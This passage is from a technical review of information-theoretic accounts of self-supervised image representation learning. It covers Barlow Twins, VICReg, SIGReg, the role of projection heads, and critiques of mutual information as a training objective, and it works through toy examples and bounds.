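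The proof is cleaner for clustering methods, which replace the second output with its cluster label, W2, and train the network to predict W2 from Z1. By the data processing inequality, I(Z1;W2) ≤ I(Z1;Z2), so a lower bound on the first is also a lower bound on the second. Clusters of equal size keep the entropy of W2 close to its maximum, the logarithm of the number of clusters. That maximum also limits how much information the labels can preserve, which is about 10 bits for a thousand clusters.

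Distillation methods are the difficult case for this view. BYOL's loss contains only a prediction term, which does nothing to prevent collapse. *Stable and Causal Inference for Discriminative Self-supervised Deep Visual Representations* (2023) derives a hidden entropy term that comes from BYOL's extra prediction network and cancels without that network. But when Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trained BYOL with a batch of 4,096 images, the entropy of its outputs fell slightly during training, and its probe accuracy was still 73.4%.

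Entropy has to stay above some minimum. DINO, whose outputs are probabilities over a set of categories, subtracts a running average from the target outputs so that no category dominates. Without this step, its entropy and accuracy became extremely low, but training succeeded again with an explicit entropy term.

They also replaced the original losses with a direct estimate of the bound. Accuracy rose by less than a point for SimCLR and fell by about 1.5 points for BYOL and about 2 for DINO. The change had a larger effect on stability. When they cut the batch to 512 images and changed nothing else, ordinary BYOL lost more than 20 points, while the version with the entropy term lost less than 2.5. High entropy seems to make these methods more robust to training settings, but BYOL learns good features without maximising it.

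*Information Flow in Self-Supervised Learning* proves that Barlow Twins, which uses a decorrelation loss, maximises forms of mutual information and joint entropy computed from the eigenvalues of similarity matrices. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2023) shows algebraically that contrastive and covariance-based losses are equivalent under limited assumptions. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) fits SwAV and DINO to a multi-view InfoMax objective and builds its own training method from a lower bound.

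### Barlow Twins, a bottleneck that rewards entropy

The loss that best shows how close the two positions can be is one whose designers presented it as an information bottleneck. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, pass two views through the same network. Over a batch, they compute the correlation Cij between coordinate i of the first output and coordinate j of the second. The loss is

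L = Σi (1 − Cii)² + λ Σi Σj≠i Cij²

The first term is zero when every coordinate agrees perfectly across partners, and the second is zero when different coordinates are uncorrelated. With a ResNet-50, Barlow Twins reached 73.2% on the ImageNet probe, the same as VICReg.

The derivation begins with a bottleneck whose input is the altered view V and whose target is the original image X:

min I(Z;V) − β I(Z;X)

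The output should hold little information about the particular view and a lot about the image from which it came. Writing each mutual information as a difference of entropies gives

[ H(Z) − H(Z|V) ] − β [ H(Z) − H(Z|X) ]

The encoder is deterministic, so the view fixes the output and H(Z|V) is zero. (For real-valued outputs, this requires rounding to some fixed precision.) Collecting terms and dividing by β leaves

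H(Z|X) + ((1−β)/β) H(Z)

H(Z|X) measures how much the output varies among views of one image, and minimising it makes the output invariant across those views. When β is above 1, the factor (1−β)/β on the output's entropy is negative, so minimising the objective increases that entropy. When β is 1 or below, a constant output minimises the objective, and Zbontar and colleagues set that case aside.

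With β = 3 in the toy world, the factor is −2/3. The shape has 2 bits of entropy and does not vary between views, so it scores −1.33. Shape and colour together score 1 − 2 = −1, the whole view scores −0.67 and a constant scores 0. The shape has the lowest score, so it is the best choice, as it was under the ordinary bottleneck.

In general, each bit about the image lowers the score by (β−1)/β, and each bit that only reflects the alteration raises it by 1/β. The objective therefore preserves everything the alterations leave intact and compresses only what they change. As β grows, the penalty for an alteration bit shrinks toward zero, so at very large β a copy of the whole view scores almost as well as the shape.

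Several approximations separate this objective from the loss that Zbontar and colleagues train with:

- They assume that the outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, whose entropy depends only on the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix.
- They replace the factor (1−β)/β with −λ, where λ is a positive constant that they tune.
- Optimising the determinant directly gave weaker results, so they penalise squared correlations between coordinates instead.
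- They compute those correlations between the two outputs, although the derivation calls for correlations within one output. The difference in performance was small.
- In place of the entropy given the image, they use the agreement between partners, 1 − Cii.

Zbontar and colleagues justify replacing the entropy terms by noting that the new terms have the same optimum as the old ones. Away from the optimum they can differ a lot. If an output has two coordinates, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, then under the Gaussian assumption the correlation lowers the entropy by about 1.2 bits. As the correlation approaches 1, the entropy falls without limit, but the sum of the two squared correlations never exceeds 2. The best value of λ in their experiments was 0.005. In the formula, that would correspond to a β of about 1.005, just above the point of collapse, but the conversion is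 no longer meaningful because the replacements changed the units.

Both terms are necessary in practice. In 300-epoch runs, the full loss reached 71.4% on the probe, the agreement term alone reached 57.3%, and the decorrelation term alone reached 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Zbontar and colleagues also tried IMAX, an older loss that Becker and Hinton introduced around 1990 and that uses the determinants directly, but could not make it work on ImageNet.

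### VICReg and randomness in the input

Barlow Twins' derivation leaves a problem with deterministic networks unresolved. If such a network's outputs are real numbers, the information they hold about the input can be infinite, and no loss can raise or lower it. Adding noise to the network solves this, but most networks in use have no such noise. *An Information Theory Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization* (Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) keeps the network deterministic and places the randomness in the input.

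They model the data as a collection of small Gaussian clouds, each centred on a training image. Common image networks consist of linear layers and simple switches, so within a small enough region the network is a single linear map plus a constant. This map turns a Gaussian cloud of inputs into a Gaussian cloud of outputs with covariance AΣAᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the input cloud and A is the matrix of the local map. Across the dataset, the outputs then form a mixture of Gaussians, and entropies and conditional entropies are finite and depend on the weights.

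The rest of the derivation follows the entropy-plus-prediction bound, where choosing a Gaussian q gives VICReg's distance penalty. The entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no simple formula, so it is approximated using the overall covariance matrix. For given variances, the determinant of that matrix is largest when the coordinates are uncorrelated. VICReg's variance and covariance penalties together therefore roughly serve to keep the entropy high.

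This last step is the weak one. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance, so the determinant gives only an upper limit on the mixture's entropy, and raising that limit does not guarantee that the entropy rises. The earlier code for the four toy shapes, which fills three uncorrelated coordinates with +1 and −1, satisfies both penalties perfectly but holds only 2 bits.

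### A Gaussian target

LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, closes that gap by specifying the entire distribution of the outputs. Its regulariser, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), pushes the outputs toward a standard Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction.

Testing directly whether a batch of long vectors follows a Gaussian is hard. SIGReg, as Domb describes it, avoids this by projecting the outputs onto many random directions, which turns each vector into a single number per direction. For each direction, it applies the Epps–Pulley test, which measures how far a set of numbers departs from a bell curve, and then it averages the results. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projections in all directions are standard Gaussian, so is the whole distribution. The four toy shapes fail this test because a projection onto any one coordinate gives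 only the values +1 and −1. Sixteen points can approximate a bell curve better than four, so the regulariser on its own favours an encoder that also keeps colour and position, while the view-matching term in LeJEPA's loss favours discarding them.

Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian because they found that it minimises the risk of error on later prediction tasks. Domb tried to derive this choice from the information bottleneck. Some steps in the derivation are exact, but others are decisions Domb made.

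The case for preservation begins with the exact result that the optimal bottleneck code depends on an input x only through p(Y|x), the probability of each answer Y given x. For a task with K possible answers, p(Y|x) is a list of K probabilities that sum to 1, so the code can take its values in the space of such lists, called the probability simplex.

Without labels, nobody knows which predictions are common, so Domb applies the maximum entropy principle and treats all points of the simplex as equally likely, a distribution called the flat Dirichlet. This is a plausible way to express ignorance, but the bottleneck objective does not imply it. It also fits many image tasks poorly. When the image determines the answer, as it does for the toy shapes, every prediction gives one answer a probability of 1, so all the predictions lie at the corners of the simplex.

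Two exact steps connect the flat Dirichlet to the Gaussian. Dividing K independent draws from an exponential distribution by their sum gives a point that follows the flat Dirichlet. Each exponential draw is in turn the sum of the squares of two independent standard Gaussians. For a task with two answers, take four such Gaussians a, b, c and d. The ratio

(a² + b²) / (a² + b² + c² + d²)

is uniform between 0 and 1, as the probability of the first answer should be.

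The final step, requiring the code to consist of 2K independent Gaussians, is also a choice. Many other codes can produce uniform predictions too, because the prediction depends only on a² + b², not on the angle of the point (a, b). The unused angles add K log 2π of entropy, or about 26.5 bits for ten classes. Domb prefers the Gaussian because it makes training numerically smoother than working on the simplex. Using the second view in place of the missing label is another choice.

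The derivation therefore shows that SIGReg is compatible with the bottleneck, but not that the bottleneck requires it. Domb's four experiments don't settle whether it does, since none of them trains with SIGReg. Kappiyath and colleagues derive the same Gaussian more directly, as the distribution with the most entropy for a fixed variance. Their account shows that the result depends on this constraint, and that fixing the length of the outputs instead would lead to a uniform distribution on the sphere.

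Domb's version of the objective also contains the change of sign that appears in Barlow Twins. With an input X, a target Y and a code W, the bottleneck becomes, up to a constant,

β I(X;W|Y) + (1−β) I(X;W)

When β is above 1, the second coefficient is negative, so the objective rewards information about the input in general but applies a larger penalty to the part that the target does not account for. SIGReg keeps the entropy of the code roughly fixed, so a noisy encoder can compress only by making its output less predictable from its input.

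A direct comparison suggests that controlling the whole distribution improves accuracy only slightly. Kappiyath and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs with each regulariser, changing nothing else in the setup. Their own method, EBReg, trains a small second network to estimate where the outputs are crowded and pushes them away from there. The effective rank measures roughly how many dimensions the representation uses.

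| Regulariser | Probe accuracy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 68.02% | 1,368 |
| SIGReg | 66.42% | 1,256 |
| EBReg | 67.92% | 1,431 |

With the agreement term alone, the network collapsed. VICReg, which controls only variances and correlations, had the highest accuracy, and EBReg had the highest rank. In a much larger network, adding EBReg to an existing method raised the effective rank from 527 to 957, while accuracy rose only from 79.33% to 79.41%. A representation that uses more dimensions can hold more information, but in these results the extra room didn't appear to help much on ImageNet once training had avoided collapse.

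### When the views leave something out

ImageNet classification may also be a poor test of the benefits of preservation, because crops and colour distortions rarely change what kind of object a photograph shows. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives the strongest theoretical argument for keeping more than the views share. The argument concerns tasks that need information the alterations remove.

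They compare two codes of V1 that are sufficient for V2: the minimal one, Z_min, and any other, Z_suf. For a task Y, their theorem states that

I(V1;Y) = I(Z_min;Y) + I(V1;Y|V2)

I(Z_suf;Y) = I(Z_min;Y) + I(Z_suf;Y|V2)

The proof splits a code's information about the task into a part that V2 also provides and a part that V2 does not. All sufficient codes have the same amount of the first part, because they all keep everything that the views share. The minimal code has none of the second part, so no other sufficient code can have less information about the task.

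Suppose the task in the toy world is to name the colour of V1. The minimal code keeps only the shape, so it holds 0 bits about the colour. The code that keeps both shape and colour is also sufficient for V2, and it holds the full 1 bit.

Tsai and colleagues use the same mathematics to defend compression, but they rely on the multi-view assumption that ε is small. Wang and colleagues drop that assumption. In their example, a video and its soundtrack may share enough information to identify a person but not enough to track an object across the screen.

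Unlike Tsai and colleagues' inequality, the equalities also assume that the minimal code contains no information about V1 that cannot be predicted from V2. This is true in the toy world because the views share all of the shape and none of the colour. It can fail when the views partly share a feature. Suppose we change the alterations so that the colours of two partners match three times in four. The colours now share only 0.19 bits. But a red view and a blue view lead to different predictions about the partner, so a sufficient code must distinguish them, and the minimal code keeps the full bit of colour. That code therefore solves the colour task perfectly, although the theorem predicts a shortfall of 0.81 bits.

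The ranking still holds, because the minimal code can always be computed from any other sufficient code and so never contains more information about the task. The size of the gap can change, though, because when sharing is partial the minimal code loses at most I(V1;Y|V2) of task information and may lose much less.

Since the later task is unknown during training, Wang and colleagues propose to raise the information that each representation holds about its own view:

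max I(Z1;Z2) + λ1 I(Z1;V1) + λ2 I(Z2;V2)

They implement the added terms in two ways. The first is to train a decoder to reconstruct the view from the representation. Since I(Z;V) = H(V) − H(V|Z) and the entropy of the view is fixed, a better reconstruction means more information. The second is to add Gaussian noise of fixed size to the representation and push the representations of different images apart. With fixed noise, I(Z;V) equals H(Z) minus a constant, so this version maximizes the same entropy term as InfoMax. Both versions improved results in their experiments, mainly on datasets other than the one used for training.

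The added terms reward any information about the view, whether or not a task needs it. In the toy world, shape with colour and shape with position each hold 3 bits about V1, so the objective scores them equally, but only the first helps with the colour task. An encoder has to keep all 4 bits to be sure of serving tasks that need either colour or position. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra information may be noise for a given task and may increase the number of labelled examples needed, the same effect that Shamir and colleagues' bound associates with larger codes. They therefore leave λ1 and λ2 to be tuned for each later task.

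## A third position: discard information at the loss, keep it one step earlier

Wang and colleagues' added terms require one output both to agree across views and to describe its own view in full. A network with a projector can split these requirements between two outputs, because the loss depends only on the projector's output Z, while later tasks use the encoder's output R. A third position therefore applies the compression argument to Z and the preservation argument to R, so that R keeps the information the two views do not share and the projector discards it.

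Some methods already follow this pattern. Lee and colleagues' C-SimCLR penalises superfluous information in Z but passes R to the later task.

### Compression in Z and compression in R

Z depends on the view only through R, so the chain rule splits the superfluous information in R into two parts:

I(V1;R|V2) = I(V1;Z|V2) + I(V1;R|Z,V2)

The first term on the right is the information that reaches the loss, and the second is the information the projector removes. Training can push the first term to zero without changing the second, so a compressed Z does not imply a compressed R.

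In the earlier toy network, the encoder copies the whole view (4 bits) and the projector passes on only the shape (2 bits), so a classifier can read the colour from R but not from Z. If the projector writes the shape as three uncorrelated coordinates of +1 and −1, all three VICReg penalties are zero, so the loss is at its minimum. Z is then as compressed as Federici and colleagues would want, while R keeps all the information the InfoMax principle requires.

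The loss does not require this arrangement, though. Suppose another encoder outputs only the three shape coordinates and its projector copies them. Z is the same as before for every input, so the loss is still zero, but R now holds 2 bits and no classifier can recover the colour from it. An encoder that kept the colour and dropped the position would have the same loss.

The data processing inequality, I(Y;R) ≥ I(Y;Z), holds for all these networks, including the one in which R and Z contain the same information. It allows R to keep information about Y that Z discards, but it doesn't explain why this happens.

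### Two bounds on the information in R

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head Is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, tried to explain what a projector does for the encoder by proving two bounds on I(Y;R). They write Z1 for the encoder's output, Z2 for the projector's output and R for the training target. In the notation used here, these are R, Z and S. They assume that information flows in one direction:

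Y → X → R → Z → S

Y is the label behind the input X. S is the training signal, which determines the outputs that the loss pulls together and those it pushes apart. Each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Their lower bound is

I(Y;R) ≥ I(R;S) − I(R;Z) + I(S;Y)

S adds nothing about Y once R is known, so I(Y;R) equals I(Y;R,S), which is H(R,S) − H(R,S|Y). The first term expands to H(R) + H(S) − I(R;S). Since I(R;S) ≤ I(R;Z), replacing I(R;S) with I(R;Z) can only lower the total. The second term, H(R,S|Y), expands to H(S|Y) + H(R|S,Y). Replacing H(R|S,Y) with H(R|S), which is at least as large, can only lower the total again, and this gives the bound.

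Ouyang and colleagues treat I(S;Y) as a constant and derive a design rule from the other two terms. R should share much information with the training signal, and Z should share little with R. The projector should therefore act as an information bottleneck that filters out whatever the contrastive objective does not need.

The upper bound is

I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;Z) − I(R;Z) + H(R)

The proof takes one step. The information R contains about the task is the sum of what Z also contains, I(Y;Z), and what only R contains, I(Y;R|Z). The second term is at most H(R|Z), the uncertainty about R that remains once Z is known, which equals H(R) − I(R;Z). A smaller I(R;Z) raises this bound too, and Ouyang and colleagues take that as further support for their rule.

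### Why the bounds do not establish the rule

The inequality that Ouyang and colleagues use to prove the lower bound also shows its weakness. Because I(R;S) never exceeds I(R;Z), the first two terms of the bound never add up to more than zero, so the bound is at most I(S;Y). But the data processing inequality, applied to the same chain, already gives

I(Y;R) ≥ I(Y;S)

This plain bound does not involve the projector, and the longer bound is never tighter. Reducing I(R;Z) can at best raise the longer bound to match the plain one.

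Ouyang and colleagues also argue that performance should fall without a projector, because I(R;Z) is then at its maximum. But a low lower bound does not mean that R holds little information about the task. Suppose that R and Z are copies of the toy view, S is the second view and the task is to name the shape. The longer bound is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0 bits, although R holds all 2 bits about the shape, as the plain bound guarantees.

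The upper bound has the opposite problem and can rise without any gain in task information. The table compares four toy encoders whose projectors all output only the shape. S is again the second view, and the task is now to name the colour of V1. All amounts are in bits.

| Representation R | I(R;Z) | Lower bound | Actual I(Y;R) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape and position | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
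| Shape and colour | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole view | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Every bit that R holds beyond Z raises the upper bound, whether or not it helps with the task. Adding the position, for example, raises the bound on information about the colour by 1 bit without providing that information.

The upper bound changes with the projector even when the encoder is fixed. Let R be the whole view, which holds 1 bit about the colour. The upper bound for the colour task is 1 bit with a projector that copies R, 2 bits with one that outputs only the shape, and 4 bits with one that outputs a constant. A projector can affect R only through the gradients it passes back during training, and neither bound describes training.

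The chain is also questionable because it places S after Z. In practice, the training signal is another view of the image, which does not come from Z. If S is that view, the chain holds only when Z keeps all the information R has about S. Suppose R is the whole toy view, Z is constant and the task is to name the shape. The lower bound is then 2 − 0 + 2 = 4 bits, although the label contains only 2.

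This matters for a third theorem, which Ouyang and colleagues use to explain why rounding the projector's outputs to a limited number of levels can help:

I(Y;R) ≥ I(Z;S) − H(Z) + I(S;Y)

They argue that an intermediate number of levels is best, because too many make H(Z) large, while too few make Z collapse and I(Z;S) small. But if Z is constant, both terms are zero and the bound reaches its maximum, I(S;Y). The bound therefore does not penalize collapse as long as I(S;Y) is constant, as they assume. If S depends on the image only through Z, as the chain requires, then I(S;Y) also falls to zero when Z collapses, so it is not constant.

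The modified projectors raised probe accuracy, so passing less information to the loss may well help in practice, but the theorems do not show why.

### The projector as a change of geometry

An explanation of why R keeps information has to involve training. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) treats the projector, or projection head, as a trainable preconditioner, a change of coordinates that determines how much the loss changes with movement in each direction of R.

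The simplest case is a linear projector, which multiplies the representation by a matrix W. Ignoring the normalisation of the outputs, the similarity between two outputs is

(W r1)ᵀ(W r2) = r1ᵀ(WᵀW) r2

Training W therefore amounts to learning a way of measuring similarity between representations. For a nonlinear projector, the matrix J(r) of its slopes at the point r takes the place of W, and the measure becomes

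G(r) = J(r)ᵀJ(r)

If the representation moves by a small step v, Z moves by a squared distance of approximately vᵀG(r)v. Some directions in R can matter a lot to the loss while others do not matter at all.

Suppose an alteration changes an image's hue gradually. The representation then moves along a curve, and v is the curve's direction at r. If the projector's output does not change with the hue, the chain rule gives J(r)v = 0, so vᵀG(r)v = 0. The measure G is then singular along v, so movement in that direction has no effect on Z. For example, if R has one coordinate for shape and one for hue, and the projector returns only the shape coordinate, R can move any distance along the hue coordinate without changing Z.

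Chaudhry turns this into a statement about Fisher information, which measures how precisely one can recover a small change in a setting, here the strength of an alteration, from a noisy output. Let F_R and F_Z be the Fisher information matrices for R and Z, and let A be the space of directions in which the alterations move R. If the projector is invariant to the alterations, then

rank(F_Z) ≤ rank(F_R) − dim(A)

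Chaudhry concludes that the encoder preserves the information that the projector destroys, and that engineers therefore have to discard the projector to recover it. In the proof, Chaudhry assumes that the encoder is not already invariant to the alterations, and justifies this by the encoder's random initialisation and large capacity. The assumption is plausible at the start of training, but the dispute is about whether it is still true at the end. If the encoder has become invariant, R no longer changes with the alterations, so rank(F_R) and dim(A) are both zero and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. The theorem therefore explains how Z loses information while assuming that R still has it.

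### Linear and nonlinear projectors

Chaudhry's result on linear projectors shows that R can lose information too. Suppose that W maps d numbers to k numbers, with k smaller than d. We can split each representation into a part that W uses and a part that it maps to zero. The loss gives no gradient for the unused part, which seems to make it a free place to store colour. But training usually includes weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly toward zero. Chaudhry models its effect on the unused part u as

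du/dt ≈ −αu

where α is a positive constant, so u shrinks toward zero. In the limit of long training, R varies along at most k dimensions. With SimCLR's sizes, a linear projector would leave R with at most 128 of its 2,048 dimensions.

The result depends on an approximation, since weight decay acts on weights and not directly on representations. The same weights may produce both the used and the unused parts of R, and the loss keeps those weights from vanishing. In the earlier *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, Cosentino, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) trained SimCLR with a linear projector from 512 to 128 dimensions, and the encoder's outputs still spanned about 512 dimensions afterwards. This suggests that ordinary training can stop well short of its limit, though it does not contradict a theorem about that limit.

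Cosentino and colleagues also explain why a nonlinear projector might constrain the encoder less than a linear one. A linear projector can become invariant by mapping to zero the directions in which alterations move R. Stronger and more varied alterations span more directions, so the projector has to discard more. Because it applies the same matrix everywhere, the encoder also has to arrange the data so that the same directions are safe to discard for every image. A projector with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, applies a separate linear map in each region of the representation space. Wider and deeper projectors have more regions, which constrains the encoder less.

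For example, suppose that R has two coordinates, a and b, and encodes the shape as the distance from the origin and the hue as the angle. Any weighted sum of a and b changes with the hue, so a linear projector can ignore the hue only by ignoring both coordinates, which also loses the shape. A nonlinear projector can output a² + b², which depends only on the shape. The encoder can then keep the hue without raising the loss, though again it does not have to.

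Chaudhry gives two further reasons why a projector might help training. First, a suitable linear projector can make the loss curve equally in all directions of a chosen subspace, so gradient descent learns them at the same speed. A nonlinear projector can do this approximately along a curved path. Chaudhry's theorems prove that such projectors exist, but not that training finds them.

The second concerns collapse. The curvature of the loss, as a function of R, is

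J(r)ᵀ H J(r) + Σi gi ∇²hi(r)

where H is the curvature of the loss as a function of Z, hi is the projector's i-th output and gi is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. For the losses that Chaudhry considers, the first term is never negative at a collapsed state. The second can be negative, which gives gradient descent a way out, but only if the projector is itself curved. It vanishes for linear projectors and almost everywhere for ReLU ones.

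The argument assumes that the projector adapts much faster than the encoder. In Chaudhry's measurements with Swish, a smooth activation, the projector's relative updates were 90 times as large as the encoder's without batch normalisation, but 0.9 times as large with it. Batch normalisation rescales activations using batch statistics, and many practical projectors use it, so this explanation may not apply to them. Escaping collapse also does not guarantee that R keeps the colour, since an encoder that outputs only the shape has not collapsed.

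### How training could leave information in the encoder

The projector may learn to ignore a feature before the encoder has lost it. Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024) analysed this in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, using small networks with a one-layer encoder and a one-layer projector. Each input is a list of independent features. An alteration randomises the sign of feature i with probability α_i and adds some noise. Training uses a contrastive loss that is easier to analyse than InfoNCE.

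In a linear network, training tends toward matching weights in the two layers. Both layers keep the same features, but if the encoder scales a feature by γ, the encoder and projector together scale it by γ². With features of size 1 and no noise, γ² = 1 − α_i. A feature that the alterations never change has weight 1 in both R and Z, while one with α_i = 0.75 has weight 0.5 in R and 0.25 in Z.

This makes the feature easier for a linear classifier to learn from few labels. It does not mean that R holds more information, since rescaling a feature by a nonzero factor is reversible. Xue and colleagues proved that R needs fewer labelled examples than Z when training gives too little weight to the feature that the task needs, for example because the alterations disturb it too much. If the alterations destroy the feature entirely (α_i = 1), its weight is zero in both R and Z.

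A nonlinear network can behave differently. Xue and colleagues used an activation that outputs zero unless the magnitude of its input exceeds a threshold. They gave the network one feature that the alterations preserve and another that the alterations destroy. They proved that, for certain starting weights, training drives Z's response to the destroyed feature to zero while R's response stays above a fixed positive value. In the toy world, the encoder would still pass on the colour, and the projector would block it.

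This result comes closest to explaining why R keeps what Z drops, because it follows the weights through training. It covers only a very simple network that processes each feature separately, depends on how training starts, and assumes no weight decay. Xue and colleagues show that with weight decay, the response of R to the destroyed feature also goes to zero, because nothing in the loss counteracts the decay of the weights that carry it. They argue that the effect is negligible in practice, since a decay of one millionth over 100 epochs shrinks a weight by only about 0.01%. That estimate counts one shrinkage per epoch, but optimisers apply weight decay at every step. With batches of 4,096 ImageNet images, 100 epochs take about 31,000 steps, so the same decay would shrink the weight by about 3%, which is still small. Stronger decay or much longer training could remove the feature.

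There is also evidence that the damage concentrates in whichever layer feeds the loss. Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, compared encoders trained with and without a projector on three image datasets. Without one, the last layer of the encoder, which they describe as a makeshift projector, lost most of its variation along many directions, while the layer before it barely changed. Their mathematical analysis of linear layers shows that a collapsed direction in one layer's output does not imply a collapsed direction in the layer before it. An encoder could therefore keep its information when the layer after it collapses, but the analysis does not show that earlier layers always keep theirs.

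### A buffer between the loss and later tasks

Even if R keeps more than Z, the extra information helps only if a later task needs it. One current explanation for discarding the projector, according to *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026), is that training makes Z too specialised for invariance, which typical later tasks do not require.

In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) focus on the mismatch between a network's training and its later use. They describe the projector as a buffer between the loss and the encoder that can absorb biases from training. They call cutting off the last layers after training guillotine regularisation, and relate it to transfer learning, where engineers have long reused the middle layers of a network trained for one task to solve another. The later use may involve a different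 task on the same images, or images that differ from the training data, so the best layer to keep can vary and may lie inside the projector.

This account predicts that the advantage of R over Z should shrink when the training pairs match the later task better, which the bounds on I(Y;R) do not predict. In the toy world, suppose the alterations redraw only the position. The two views then share the 3 bits for shape and colour, and the best Z keeps both. A classifier can now identify the colour from Z, so R has an advantage only for tasks that involve the position. Consistent with this, Bordes and colleagues found that Z became the better layer for predicting class labels when they used those labels to choose the positive pairs.

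If a task needs only what the views share, Z may be preferable when labels are scarce, since Shamir and colleagues' bound is tighter for smaller codes. The mismatch explains when discarding the projector helps, but not why the encoder still has the information missing from Z. That depends on training, in particular on whether the projector becomes invariant before the encoder does and whether weight decay is weak enough to leave the unused features in place.

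## The objection that mutual information is the wrong quantity

Some researchers reject mutual information, the measure all three positions rely on. It does not change under one-to-one recoding, so it is the same for a well-organised representation and a scrambled copy, even when the scrambling ruins performance on a later task.

The toy images show how much this can matter. Each view can be written as four numbers, each +1 or −1: s1 and s2 for the shape, c for the colour and p for the position. One encoder outputs these numbers unchanged. Another scrambles them into s1·c, s2·p, c and p. This loses no information, because multiplying the first number by the third recovers s1, and multiplying the second by the fourth recovers s2. Both codes hold 4 bits about the view, and with either encoder the codes for two partner views share 2 bits. The bottleneck objective consists of two mutual informations,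 so it gives both codes the same score. But a linear classifier can identify the shape every time from the plain code, while one trained on the scrambled code with the usual cross-entropy loss is right only a quarter of the time, the same as guessing, because all four shapes have the same average output.

### Changing the accuracy without changing the information

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, tested the objection on images of handwritten digits. They cut each image in half and treated the top and bottom as two views, with a separate encoder for each. They trained the encoders to raise a lower bound on the mutual information between the two outputs, either InfoNCE or NWJ. Both bounds need a critic, a function that scores how well two outputs match. They usually used a bilinear critic, which multiplies one output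 by a trained matrix and then by the other output. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the digit from the encoder's output for the top half. The same classifier on raw pixels gets about 85% accuracy, and small networks trained with labels get about 94%.

In one experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used encoders that were invertible by construction. The true mutual information between the encoders' outputs therefore always equalled that between the two halves of the image, and an exact objective would have had no gradient. Both estimates of the information still rose during training, and so did the accuracy of a linear classifier. The researchers then trained an encoder of the same invertible design to make the digits hard for a linear classifier to read. The classifier's accuracy fell below its accuracy on raw pixels, although the information again did not change.

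If the true mutual information is fixed, a lower-bound estimate of it can rise only by getting closer to the true value. A bilinear critic detects shared information only when the encoders present it in a suitable form, so training with such a critic rewards encoders for using that form. In the toy world, a bilinear critic with enough candidates detects both shared bits in the plain code. It detects neither in the scrambled code, because the products of the paired views' numbers average to zero.

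This suggests that a more powerful critic, which needs less help from the encoders, should produce worse features, and Tschannen and colleagues found that it did. With the NWJ bound, a critic network that received both encoders' outputs together gave the highest estimate, and so the tightest bound, but the resulting features barely beat raw pixels. The bilinear critic gave the lowest estimate and the best features.

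The losses also did not keep all the information they could. In another test, Tschannen and colleagues used an encoder that started out close to a plain copy of its input and could become non-invertible. They added the same random noise to both halves, so the noise counted as shared information and discarding it lowered the true mutual information. During training, the encoder became steadily harder to invert while accuracy rose. A loss presented as InfoMax was in effect suppressing part of the signal, as one would expect from Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun's account of compression without a penalty.

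In the last comparison, Tschannen and colleagues trained a convolutional encoder and a fully connected encoder of similar size until both reached the same mutual information estimate, either 2 or 4 nats (about 2.9 or 5.8 bits). The convolutional features were clearly better at both values, although the two designs perform about equally well when trained with labels.

These experiments are small, use half-digits and no projector, and do not show that information is irrelevant. On whether maximising it is a good objective, Tschannen and colleagues wrote, "Possibly, but it is clearly not sufficient." They suggested reading InfoNCE as metric learning, which trains a network to place matching items closer together than non-matching ones. With a shared encoder and a dot product as the critic, InfoNCE equals an existing metric-learning loss, up to a constant and a sign. This reading makes simple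 critics a natural choice. It also fits van den Oord and colleagues' finding that, on speech, taking negatives from the same speaker worked better, although the information bound requires negatives from all speakers.

### Information that a limited decoder can use

One response is to keep the idea of information but limit who is reading it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin by choosing a family V of permitted decoders, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y|Z) be the lowest average log loss that any decoder in the family can reach when it predicts Y from Z, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can reach without seeing Z. The usable information is

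I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

If V contains every possible decoder, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, the plain toy code has 2 usable bits about the shape and the scrambled code has none.

The data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text does but is useless to a reader who cannot break the cipher. Decryption creates usable information, and so does multiplying the right pairs of numbers in the scrambled code. A network's output can therefore contain more usable information than its input.

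This definition accounts for Tschannen and colleagues' invertible encoders, but its result depends on the chosen family of decoders, since one family may recover information that another cannot. Xu and colleagues trained features to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from one type of network, but networks of other types could still recover it. The definition also needs a label Y, which self-supervised training lacks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same definition to compare trained representations, where the choice of decoder is less of an obstacle.

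### Alignment and uniformity

To describe what a contrastive loss does reward without labels, Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, dropped the information bound and analysed the loss itself. They considered outputs of length 1, which lie on a sphere, and defined two quantities:

alignment loss = E ‖z1 − z2‖²

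uniformity loss = log E[ exp(−t ‖z − z′‖²) ]

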